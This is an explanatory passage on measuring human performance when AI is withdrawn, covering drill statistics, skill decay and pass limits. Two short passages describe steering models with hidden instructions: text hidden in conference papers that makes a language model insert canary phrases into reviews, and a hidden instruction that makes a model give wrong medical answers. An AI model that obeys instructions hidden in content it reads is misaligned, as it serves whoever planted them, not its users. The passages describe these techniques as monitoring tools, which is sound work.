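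Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian and Polish results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harmful effect may therefore fade once the tool is gone. If so, a withdrawal drill would measure people when their performance is worst. The Norwegian averages cover several months and could easily hide a bad first week, but a five-day drill would mostly measure that week. The two studies also counted different things, since the Polish rate left out one type of precancerous growth and the Norwegian rate relied on doctors' own estimates of size.

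Current evidence for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is weak, and evidence for a temporary loss comes mainly from a single study with a serious confounder. A hospital that wants to know how its own doctors perform without AI will have to measure it.

### Reliance drills

In a *reliance drill*, unlike a withdrawal drill, the AI system keeps running, and testers plant mistakes in its advice to see whether users notice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compared it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

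The organisers of a reliance drill can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct a model to make mistakes. In one example from the paper, a hidden instruction made GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question that it usually answered correctly.

How serious the planted mistake should be depends on the job. If any error would ruin the result, a small one is a fair test. If speed matters too, a quick and roughly correct answer may be better than a slow and perfect one, so the mistake has to be large enough to outweigh the time saved. When nobody can say how large that is, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a range of mistakes and asking which of the unnoticed ones the organisation can tolerate.

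A person can pass one kind of drill and fail the other. One handler in the hypothetical office may decide claims well alone but sign whatever the AI system recommends on an ordinary day. That handler needs to check the system's advice more carefully. Another may spot a bad recommendation at once but take an hour to decide a claim from scratch, and so needs practice at deciding claims.

A withdrawal drill also provides information needed to interpret a reliance drill. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so applying the definition requires knowing how well the person does alone. If a handler gets a certain type of claim wrong even without the AI system, accepting a planted mistake on such a claim may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than too much trust.

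In the simplest version of a reliance drill, users pass if they report every planted mistake, so someone who rejected all the AI system's advice would pass. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make people trust AI too little, and recommend explaining a drill's purpose to users afterwards. The organisers could also count how often users reject sound advice and calculate d′ from the two rates, as in Gan and Gan's test.

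Planted mistakes can cause harm if someone acts on them. Hunter and colleagues advise organisers to keep drills away from emergencies, and to use a separate training environment if they can't be sure of stopping a drill in time. After a drill, organisers should check whether any false advice got through and repair the damage. The hypothetical office could hold back payments on the affected claims until the organisers had removed every planted mistake. It should also leave some time between a reliance drill and a withdrawal drill, because staff who have just learned that their files contained planted mistakes will probably check more carefully than usual.

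## What a drill result proves, and for how long

Reviewers in the hypothetical claims office found errors in 12 of the 200 decisions they checked. The office's managers care more about future decisions, because they want to know how staff would cope with a real withdrawal on a date they can't predict. The drill gives them a sample to judge from, but it may be too small or unrepresentative, and it becomes less relevant as staff forget the work or leave.

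### How many decisions to review

Suppose the office wants its error rate to stay below a ceiling of 8%. The 6% that reviewers found looks safe, but a different 200 decisions from the same three days would probably have contained a different number of errors. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. Wilson's formula for the interval works well when errors are uncommon:

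```
p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
----------------------------------------
               1 + z²/n
```

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.06), n is the number of decisions (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. Because it includes 8%, the office hasn't shown that it meets its ceiling, and it hasn't shown that it misses it either. (What to do about an inconclusive result depends on the rules for passing.)

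For the whole interval to lie below 8%, reviewers could find at most eight errors in a sample of 200. If the error rate stayed at 6%, they would need to review a little over 700 decisions to get the interval below 8%. Reviewing all 1,200 and finding 72 errors would give an interval of 4.8% to 7.5%. The office would then know exactly how many of these decisions were wrong, but the error rate in the next withdrawal would still be uncertain because the claims will be different.

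Wilson's formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A handler who has misunderstood a rule will get many claims wrong for the same reason. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions reviewed per handler and ρ measures how alike one handler's decisions are. Suppose the 200 decisions came from ten handlers, 20 each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then 2.9, so the 200 decisions give only as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 2.4% to 14.2%. Spreading the same number of reviews across more handlers would give a narrower interval.

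### When nothing goes wrong

Handlers who make no errors in a drill may still have an error rate above zero. Suppose handlers in the hypothetical office decide all 100 urgent claims that arrive during the drill, and reviewers find no wrongful refusals. If the true rate of wrongful refusals were 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 claims would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%.

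The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. When there are no errors in n cases, the upper limit is about 3/n. An office that made no errors on 100 urgent claims could still wrongly refuse three families in the next 100. To bring the limit down to 1%, reviewers would need 300 urgent claims without an error.

The same reasoning applies to whole drills. If an office has a 90% chance of passing any one drill, it has a 5.2% chance of passing 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of passing 29. An office therefore needs 29 passes in a row to support a claim of at least 90% reliability at 95% confidence.

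| Drills passed in a row | Lowest reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success shows very little, because an office that would fail half its drills has an even chance of passing the first. An office that fails once needs 46 drills in total to show, with 95% confidence, that it would pass at least 90% of the time.

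Running 29 drills at four a year would take more than seven years. By then the staff, the claims and the AI system would all have changed, so the drills would no longer be repeated trials of the same thing. An organisation therefore can't establish high reliability just by counting passes, and has to rely mainly on what it measures within each drill, such as hourly output and errors, and on tests of the separate stages.

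A failed drill is often more useful than a successful one, because it tends to reveal a specific cause. If nobody can log in, one drill is enough to show the office that it has an important problem. Shelby advises firms that discover a fallback exists only on paper to treat the discovery as a resilience finding "of the first order".

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when they judge a plant by a few numbers. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) describes its measures, which include how well staff perform in emergency drills, as a broad sample that doesn't cover every aspect of a plant. The NRC set the first threshold for closer oversight so that about 95% of plants would not trigger it, which allows for random variation. When it checked an initial set of indicators against 17 plants it had already rated, the indicators generally separated poor plants from superior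 ones but were less good at distinguishing average ones. Drills probably have a similar limit. A few may expose an office that can't do the work at all, but they are unlikely to show which of two competent offices is better.

### Comparing people with a reference

The office might also want to know whether its staff still work about as well as staff did before the AI system arrived, when they made errors in 4% of decisions. A common mistake is to conclude that nothing has changed because an ordinary significance test shows no significant difference. Small samples seldom produce significant differences, so an office that reviewed very few decisions would be the most likely to make this mistake.

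A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that performance is not worse than a reference by more than a set margin. The organisers choose the reference and the margin before the drill. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in performance, and the test succeeds only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

Suppose the hypothetical office sets a margin of three percentage points. Reviewers rescore 200 decisions from before the AI system and find eight errors (4%), against 12 (6%) in the drill. The difference is two points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to +6.3. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But it also extends well past three points, so the office hasn't shown that its staff are nearly as good as they used to be.

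If those error rates held, the office would need to review about 3,600 decisions from each period to satisfy a three-point margin. That is three times as many decisions as people made in the whole drill. A five-point margin would require about 400 from each period.

### Work that people avoid

A larger sample doesn't help if people have kept the hardest work out of it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming (METR, 2026). From August 2025 it paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task before starting, and METR randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI. The data covered more than 800 tasks.

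When METR surveyed the developers, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Other developers refused to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour in an earlier experiment to $50, which probably made these problems worse, but it thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI than before.

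The results were hard to interpret. Ten developers from the earlier experiment took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones on which AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speedup of 6%, which rises to 20% after an adjustment for the missing tasks and developers, but the adjustment uses assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

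In a withdrawal drill, the same behaviour would make people look better than they are. Suppose four fifths of claims in the hypothetical office are simple, and handlers get 4% of the simple claims and 14% of the complex ones wrong. Their overall error rate is 6%. If they put all the complex claims aside until the AI system returns, reviewers will find an error rate of 4%, the same as before the AI system arrived. Reviewing more decisions would make the office more confident in that figure without correcting it.

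METR expects such selection to get worse as AI improves, and models have improved a great deal since it collected these data. If an organisation waits several years to hold its first drill, its staff may resist doing the work it most needs to test.

### Choosing staff, cases and dates

METR is considering several remedies. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from choosing easy ones, and a shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiment might persuade more of them to comply. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more of those who depend on AI might refuse to join.

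An employer has an advantage here because it can make a drill part of the job. The hypothetical office could assign claims in order of arrival and keep every assigned claim in the results, including those that handlers leave unfinished. It should also account for every handler selected. If the organisers draw ten handlers from the rota and two swap shifts to avoid the drill, they should record the swaps in the log, because a real withdrawal would have happened while those two were at work.

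Managers will also want to hold the drill in a quiet week. The organisers could instead draw the date at random from all the dates on which a withdrawal might happen, including the days after a storm, when claims surge and handlers are already busy. If some dates are too dangerous for a drill, the result doesn't cover them, and the drill report should list them.

Whether to announce the drill's date depends on the kind of withdrawal the office is preparing for. If a supplier gives six months' notice before retiring a model, staff will have time to prepare, so an announced drill is realistic. Fable 5 disappeared within hours, and only an unannounced drill would test the response to a withdrawal that sudden. A compromise is to tell staff that a drill will happen within the next three months and give the date only to those who must prevent harm to claimants.

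Evidence from hospitals suggests that testing without warning may reveal less than people expect. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the main American accreditation body introduced unannounced visits in 2006, and Australia later required short-notice assessments, in which a hospital might get 48 hours' warning. A Danish trial found that unannounced visits were no better at detecting quality problems than announced ones. This is only indirect evidence about drills. Inspectors look for problems that may have existed for months, whereas a drill also measures how quickly people respond, which they can prepare for if they are warned.

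Asking staff how well they would manage is much cheaper than running a drill, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that developers in METR's first experiment took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown applies to early 2025 tools and is weak evidence about current ones, but the misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates had been.

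### Help from other AI tools

Some people will use AI during a drill even if they have agreed not to. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning had this problem with its reviewers. It allowed one group to use language models for some purposes and barred a second group from using them at all. Nobody who strongly preferred the first group was put in the second. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers in the second group used a language model anyway, in 795 reviews.

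The organisers caught them by hiding in each paper an instruction, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The method mostly catches people who give a model the whole paper and copy its answer. It was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so many careful users probably avoided detection.

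Closer supervision seems to reduce forbidden AI use. Shen and Tamkin found that a quarter or more of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it, and then moved their experiment to a platform that allowed screen recording. They ran two more pilot studies there, with 40 participants in total, and saw nobody use AI when it was forbidden. By the rule of three, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%. In METR's first experiment, researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings.

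Even modest hidden AI use can distort a result. Suppose handlers in the hypothetical office secretly let a chatbot make a quarter of their 1,200 decisions, and the chatbot gets 2% wrong. If the overall error rate is 6%, the handlers' error rate on the other 900 decisions must be about 7.3%. Organisers can block AI tools on the office network and record screens, though neither stops someone using a phone. They should also encourage staff to admit which tools they used and for which claims, and not penalise them for it. If six handlers all turned to a chatbot to interpret the same medical report, the office has found a task its staff can't do alone.

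### Two hours and three days

A two-hour exercise can't establish that people could run a function for three days. In the hypothetical office, an exercise that began when the system stopped at 09:00 on Monday would end at 11:00, two hours before the team had assembled. The organisers could avoid this by gathering the staff and checking their passwords beforehand, but then the exercise would omit some of the slowest stages.

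A longer withdrawal also needs more people. Suppose a function runs day and night and needs six people at a time. One good team can cover a two-hour exercise. Covering three days in eight-hour shifts takes at least 18 people if nobody works more than one shift a day, and some of them must be competent and willing to work at night. Each change of shift is another chance to lose track of a half-finished case. A manager can borrow six people from other jobs for two hours without much trouble, but over three days those people's own work would pile up.

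People also get tired, and an average error rate can hide the effect. Suppose handlers in the hypothetical office make errors in 4% of decisions on Wednesday, 5% on Thursday and 9% on Friday. The average is still 6%, but Friday's rate is above the 8% ceiling, and a longer withdrawal might go much worse. If reviewers check about 67 decisions from each day, they will find roughly three errors on Wednesday, three on Thursday and six on Friday, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An office that wants to detect fatigue needs larger daily samples, especially towards the end.

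Rare cases may not come up in a short exercise. If a type of claim makes up one in every 1,000, handlers who process 100 claims in two hours have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Over the 1,200 claims of the full drill, the chance is about 70%. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance. It is more practical to add such cases from old files with known answers, and to score them separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

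A short exercise can understate how well people would do over a longer period. Staff who haven't done a job for a year will probably be at their worst in the first two hours, and may improve considerably by the third day. But nobody can tell from those two hours whether practice will improve their work more than exhaustion worsens it. Thirty-six separate two-hour exercises would add up to three days, but they wouldn't show this either, because everyone would go home and rest between them.

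An office that claims it can sustain a function's output should state how long it has tested this. If it has run the function for five days, it has little basis for saying it could do so for a month.

### When a result goes out of date

A drill held in January may be weak evidence of how an office would handle a withdrawal in December, since people forget skills they don't use. Research reviewed by Gan and Gan suggests that people lose skill at cognitive tasks, and at tasks that demand accuracy, faster than at physical ones. Deciding insurance claims is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so a claims office should expect its skills to fade relatively quickly.

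Airline pilots show the same contrast within one job. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which Gan and Gan summarise, pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Similarly, an office's handlers might remember how to fill in every screen but no longer know which claims to doubt. A drill that tested only whether they could complete the forms would not detect this loss.

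Long experience does not fully protect people from losing a skill. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Pilots with more recent practice may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that practice made them fly better. But it suggests that an office should record when each handler last decided claims unaided, as well as how many years they have worked there.

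Some regulators set minimum amounts of recent practice:

| Who | Minimum | How recent |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts | Each calendar quarter |
| US airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft | Previous 90 days |

Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return to the job. They also take an operating test every year and practise certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The NRC allows longer for the wider emergency team, counting how many people in key positions have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the previous eight quarters.

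These periods range from three months to two years, and nobody derived them from evidence about AI. A claims office can borrow their structure but can't simply copy the lengths. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would set the minimum according to how many errors people must be able to catch. Hours are easier to count, but a handler could spend 40 hours on simple claims and learn nothing about difficult ones.

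An organization that recommends practice also needs records of it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator would have difficulty determining how often pilots did so.

A drill result expires with time, but also when the team or its work changes, for example if four of the ten handlers in the drill have left or the office has started selling a new kind of policy. The office should list such changes in advance and hold another drill when one occurs, even if the last was only a month ago.

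### Holding skill in reserve

People also go on losing skill after a withdrawal begins, if the work they do then doesn't keep them in practice and new training takes time to help. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start to get through this period:

```
starting stock  =  requirement / q^(L − 1)

q = share of skill that survives each period
L = number of periods before new training begins to help
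```

In their example, the organisation needs a skill level of 1 for every decision. It loses 10% of its skill each period, so q is 0.9, and training that begins when the AI system stops first helps after four periods. People make the first decision immediately, before they have lost anything, so the stock has to survive three rounds of loss:

| Decision | If it starts with 1 | If it starts with 1.372 |
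|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly what it needs falls short by the second decision. To last until the training helps, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, times what it needs. If training took eight periods to help instead of four, it would have to start with about 2.09 times what it needs.

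Gan and Gan measure skill with the square of the sensitivity index, after subtracting what people without specialist training would score. Suppose, for example, that reviewers must always catch at least half of faulty cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If they catch exactly half at the start, they will catch only about 41% by the fourth decision. To still catch half by then, they must start by catching about 60%.

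A drill result can therefore expire sooner than it seems to. Suppose a drill measures a skill level of 1.5 when the requirement is 1. If skill declines by 10% per period, it stays above 1 for three periods, so a manager might schedule the next drill for then. But if a withdrawal could begin at any time, the organisation needs a level of at least 1.372 throughout, and its skill falls to 1.35 after one period.

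The 10% loss is hypothetical, and an organisation would find its own rate of loss hard to measure. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure squared sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.8. The loss over one period in their simulation is 0.37, far too small for such a test to detect. The organisation would need to test people at longer intervals, use many more cases, or combine the results of many people.

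The reserve can be smaller if trained staff are already due to arrive, if the organisation can safely delay its decisions, or if doing the work during a withdrawal keeps people in practice, as it often will. But a plan to start training people after the AI system stops does not help with decisions they must make before they finish training.

### Recovering lost skill

If people have already lost most of their skill, the office also needs to know how long they would take to regain it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model in which this depends on how much capability remains. Once people do all the work themselves, their skill recovers at this rate:

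```
rate of recovery  =  α (H + ε)(1 − H)

H = current skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full)
α = speed of learning
ε = capacity to relearn the work from almost nothing
```

People in the model learn by building on what they already know, so recovery is slow when H and ε are both small. In the main analysis, recovery takes 28.0 units of time when ε is 0.25, which represents a person who retains some traces of the skill, and 77.8 units when ε is 0.01, which represents an institution that has lost nearly everything. Park and colleagues conclude that organisations should preserve training programmes, documents and apprenticeships, which help people relearn.

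That advice is sensible, but the numbers are not useful for planning because their units do not correspond to days or months. The paper's supplement also gives a very different figure, about 2,000 units to get from no skill to half of full skill when ε is 0.01, but solving the equation with the supplement's values gives only about 92. The paper's claim that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation therefore has little support.

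The evidence behind the model is thin too. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in each of four fields from a single observed decline, which isn't enough to test the model. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on some tasks as a 38% loss of capability, although many of those pilots may have only just failed. The model's most striking prediction is that human skill collapses suddenly once AI passes a certain level of capability, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this over time.

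An office can get a more useful figure by timing its own trainees. Gan and Gan propose using the time trainees take to become competent as an estimate of how long new training takes to help. This tends to overestimate the delay, which is the safer error, because most trainees can do some useful work before they are fully competent.

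## What should count as passing

The hypothetical claims office resumed work after 48 hours, restarted 30% of its open claims, finished the week with a backlog of 3,872 and made errors in about 6% of its decisions. Whether that counts as a pass depends on the standard the office chooses. The standard could be the AI system's current performance, people's performance before the office used the AI system, the best that present staff can do, or the point at which harm to claimants becomes intolerable.

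| Reference level | Claims decided a day | Errors | Does the drill meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system now | 1,000 | 2% | No |
| People before the AI system | 600 | 4% | No |
| Present staff at their best | 400 | 6% | Yes, by definition |
| Intolerable harm | At least 400 | At most 8% | Volume yes, errors uncertain |

### Choosing a reference level

The AI system's performance is a poor pass mark, although the gap between it and people is worth reporting. Claimants in the hypothetical office are used to a system that is wrong 2% of the time, so a higher error rate is a loss to them. Some people will also have planned around its speed, like a garage that orders parts on credit because the insurer pays the same day. But handlers can match the system's accuracy only at 300 decisions a day, so the office would need more than three times as many of them to match its volume too. In Gan and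 Gan's simulation, people working alone would need over three times the specialist skill of even the best-practised organisation to catch as many errors as they do with the strongest checker. The pass mark would also rise with every upgrade, so staff who passed in March could fail in April without getting any worse. And if the office withdrew the system because it was faulty, the system's performance might be too low a standard.

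People's earlier performance is a more realistic standard, since people once achieved it and customers tolerated it. It is also the right comparison for checking whether staff have lost skill. But in the hypothetical office, even the old output of 600 claims a day would no longer keep up with incoming claims. Many organisations never recorded their old error rate, and some functions were never done by people. The old process may also no longer exist. The American Banker opinion article *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* says that banks have cut back their earlier manual procedures as they streamlined work around AI, and questions whether today's staff could run them at scale.

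Managers in the middle of a withdrawal need a target they can reach, and a limit based on what present staff can do gives them one, but that limit gets looser as staff get worse. Suppose the hypothetical office allows an error rate a quarter higher than in its last drill, and skill fades just fast enough to use up the allowance each time. The office would pass four drills in a row while its error rate rose from 6% to 7.5%, then 9.4%, 11.7% and 14.6%.

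A limit based on harm doesn't move this way, because a family with nowhere to live needs a decision just as soon even when the handlers are out of practice. British financial regulators base their limits on harm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, sets the limit where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to one or more of a firm's clients, according to its *Operational resilience* (2026).

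This approach is weak because "intolerable" is vague. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that the FCA chose not to define the term, because it varies between firms and sectors, and instead listed factors to consider, such as how many customers are affected and how vulnerable they are. In its earlier guidance, *Operational resilience*, the FCA reported that firms had set a wide range of tolerances and gave little explanation of where harm became intolerable. A firm could pick a number it could easily meet and call it the limit of harm. Even a limit set honestly allows a lot of harm short of intolerable. The hypothetical office's 8% ceiling, for example, is twice its staff's former error rate.

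Harm is still the best basis for a limit, because people can debate it using evidence of what happens to claimants. The drill report should include the other levels for comparison. If current staff can't meet a limit based on harm, the office should keep the limit and reconsider how much it delegates.

### Working out the limits

The PRA suggests that a firm find the limit by judging the effect of losing a service for a certain time. If the effect is tolerable, the firm considers longer disruptions until it reaches one with an intolerable effect. The PRA looks mainly at risks to the firm, its policyholders and the financial system, but the same steps work for harm to claimants. The following judgements for the hypothetical office are invented.

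Most claimants can wait a little over four days, after which those who need a car for work begin to lose pay. The limit on the time to resume has to be shorter than that, because claims are already waiting when people start. If handlers reach steady output after 72 hours and take claims in order of arrival, the longest wait is about 4.2 days, so the limit is 72 hours. According to the FCA, firms commonly leave a similar margin between their recovery time objectives and their impact tolerances. (People whose homes are unfit to live in must have a decision within two days, so some handlers would have to start on those claims sooner. A full scorecard would give them a line of their own.)

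The garages and builders who do repairs for the insurer can cope with slow payment for about 13 days. A five-day withdrawal leaves eight days to clear the backlog. Once the AI system returns, it has spare capacity for 500 claims a day, so the backlog limit is 8 × 500, or 4,000 claims.

The office bases its error limit on the most serious kind of error, wrongful refusals. The appeals team can find and reverse about eight of these before the families run out of money. One of the 12 errors in the drill sample was a wrongful refusal, so eight wrongful refusals correspond to about 96 errors of all kinds, or 8% of the 1,200 decisions people make in the drill. Because that ratio rests on a single case, a separate limit on wrongful refusals would be safer.

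A shortage of inspectors limits how many claims the office can restart. One in five claimants who have to start again has lost the receipts or thrown away the damaged item, so an inspector has to visit. The office can make 15 extra visits, so it can restart 75 of its 300 open claims, or 25%.

An outsider could challenge any of these judgements. A builder might say that 13 days without payment would bankrupt the business, and the managers could then work out a stricter backlog limit. They could not have that discussion if they had copied the limit from last year's result.

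The office should also check its limits against each other. If people resumed on Thursday morning, exactly 72 hours after the withdrawal, and worked at the drill's pace, they would make only 752 correct decisions by Friday evening. The backlog would be 4,248, over the limit. To stay within it, they would have to resume before noon on Wednesday or make 500 correct decisions a day. The backlog limit is therefore stricter than the 72-hour limit.

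### Limits at peak load

The PRA expects impact tolerances to apply at peak times as well as in normal circumstances. Customers often depend on a service most when it is busiest.

If a storm raised arrivals in the hypothetical office to 1,500 claims a day and handlers performed exactly as they did in the drill, the five-day backlog would be 6,372 claims instead of 3,872. The AI system can decide only 1,500 claims a day when it returns, so the backlog would stay at 6,372 until arrivals fell. In a quiet week with 700 claims a day, the same handlers would finish with a backlog of 2,372.

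The backlog limit should stay at 4,000 after a storm rather than rise, because builders run out of money just as quickly then. The office should plan for more capacity or fewer arrivals. An office that can't safely hold a drill in its busiest week can at least combine its ordinary results with peak arrivals, as in this calculation, and report both backlogs.

### A floor or the lowest expected cost

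A *floor* is a minimum level of performance that must be met every time the AI system is withdrawn. An organisation could instead choose the level of skill that minimises the sum of the cost of practice and the expected harm from errors.

The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the hypothetical office expects a sudden withdrawal once in 50 years, and thinks unpractised staff would do £1 million more harm than practised ones. Practice then saves an average of £20,000 a year. If it costs £50,000 a year, an office that minimises expected cost will not pay for it. An office with a floor may still have to, because the floor applies however unlikely a withdrawal is.

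A serious argument for the expected-cost approach is that the office might prevent more harm overall by spending the £50,000 on checking the AI system's everyday decisions. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker misses the fewest errors over the long run, even though it misses 41.3% of errors during interruptions, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker.

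But the calculation needs a probability that few organisations can estimate. A customer of Fable 5 could hardly have estimated the chance of losing it three days after its release. Gan and Gan point out that a floor doesn't require the probability or length of rare interruptions. It also works better when errors and interruptions have a common cause, such as a system change that disables the checker and introduces faults at the same time. In that case, an organisation that had assumed a constant error rate would have kept too little skill.

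Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of a skill floor. In their example, each organisation must always have enough skill to catch at least 50% of errors without its checker. The costs are in the model's own units, and all the organisations start with the same skill.

| AI checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Added by the floor | Added if the organisation bears only 30% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
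| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Strongest | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.190 |

The floor adds nothing to the cost for organisations with the two weaker checkers, because they would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15%. In these simulations, an organisation could buy the strongest checker, pay to keep its people in practice, and still have a total cost of 0.807, a third less than with the middle checker and no floor.

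An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to maintain its people's skill. With the middle checker, one that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its people catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails instead of 50%. An insurer may well be in this position, since claimants suffer most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. Making it liable for more of that harm would help, but Gan and Gan note that even a fully accountable organisation can fall below a floor if nobody requires it to meet one.

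A floor on the share of errors caught must also come with a limit on false alarms. If the organisation with the strongest checker let its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during an interruption, its people would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, and would meet the 50% floor without being any more skilled.

A floor is the better choice for a function that an organisation wants to be able to take back, because a low average cost is little help to managers who discover a fault but can't switch the system off. Cost still matters in deciding how high to set the floor and how to meet it.

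### A 72-hour proposal and an electricity standard

One AI safety proposal would have institutions show that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice, while keeping errors within agreed bounds. It applies the idea to chemical plants, where an AI system may choose process settings and sort alarms. A plant might have to show that people can hold a unit stable within 30 minutes of losing the AI system. The proposal gives the 30 minutes as an illustration and warns that plants may find they need much longer.

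This proposal requires people to keep going for at least 72 hours, while the hypothetical claims office gives them up to 72 hours to start. An office that needed 48 hours to resume would meet its own limit but fail the proposal on the first morning. A chemical plant needs a shorter starting limit than a claims office because an unstable process can cause harm within minutes. How long people should be able to keep going depends on how long a withdrawal could last, and general access to Fable 5 was off for nineteen days. A single number for every sector is useful mainly for getting institutions to run the test at all.

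Great Britain has a more developed standard for restoring electricity after a nationwide power cut. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* gives a deadline of 31 December 2026 for having this capability. The targets are based on peak national demand, so they allow for a failure at a busy time.

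According to BEIS's *Introducing a new 'Electricity System Restoration Standard'* (2021), a statement from the government department then responsible for energy, a task group weighed the cost of faster restoration against the low likelihood and high impact of a national failure. The resulting minimum targets are legally binding and apply however unlikely the failure was.

Its two stages would suit a withdrawal drill. The hypothetical office's minimum of 400 claims a day prevents the worst harm for a while, but the backlog still grows by 624 claims a day. If the AI system might never return, the office also needs a later target, such as correctly deciding all 1,000 daily arrivals within 30 days. Passing the five-day drill gives very little evidence about whether the office could meet that later target.

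NESO appears to be on course. In September, the energy regulator Ofgem published its *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. It found that NESO had delivered, "to a high standard", what the industry needs to meet the standard, though some of the work could have been faster.

The evidence comes largely from models, exercises and reports by the companies involved. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, describes a model in which the first block of customers gets power back within 2.5 hours and further blocks follow every ten minutes. Companies with 83% of the generating capacity under NESO agreements had confirmed that by the deadline they could withstand 72 hours without outside power. NESO considered this sufficient and planned selective on-site checks for later years. NESO gave its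 highest overall risk rating to the possibility that the model's assumptions would diverge from what the industry expects.

NESO can't black out the country to check whether it can restore power. Most offices can switch off an AI system for a few days, so they have less excuse for relying on modelling instead of a real test. The comparison is limited because grid engineers bring back the same equipment, while a withdrawal drill tests whether people can take over the AI system's work.

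### The scorecard

The hypothetical office can now compare its results with its limits. The last column shows each result as a percentage of its limit, so anything above 100% is too high.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resume | 72 hours | 48 hours | 67% |
| Open claims restarted | 25% | 30% | 120% |
| Backlog after five days | 4,000 | 3,872 | 97% |
| Errors | 8% | 6% (interval 3.5% to 10.2%) | 75% |

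The average share is 90%, so the office would pass if it graded itself on the average. It fails if every measure must be within its limit, because staff restarted too many claims.

The average passes because a quick start makes up for the restarted claims. With the other results unchanged, the office could have restarted 40% of the open claims and still passed. Changing the weights wouldn't help much, because the office would fail only if restarts counted for more than half of the total. But a claimant who has lost the receipts gains nothing from the office's speed on Wednesday. If each limit marks a point where harm becomes intolerable, good results on other measures can't make up for breaking that limit.

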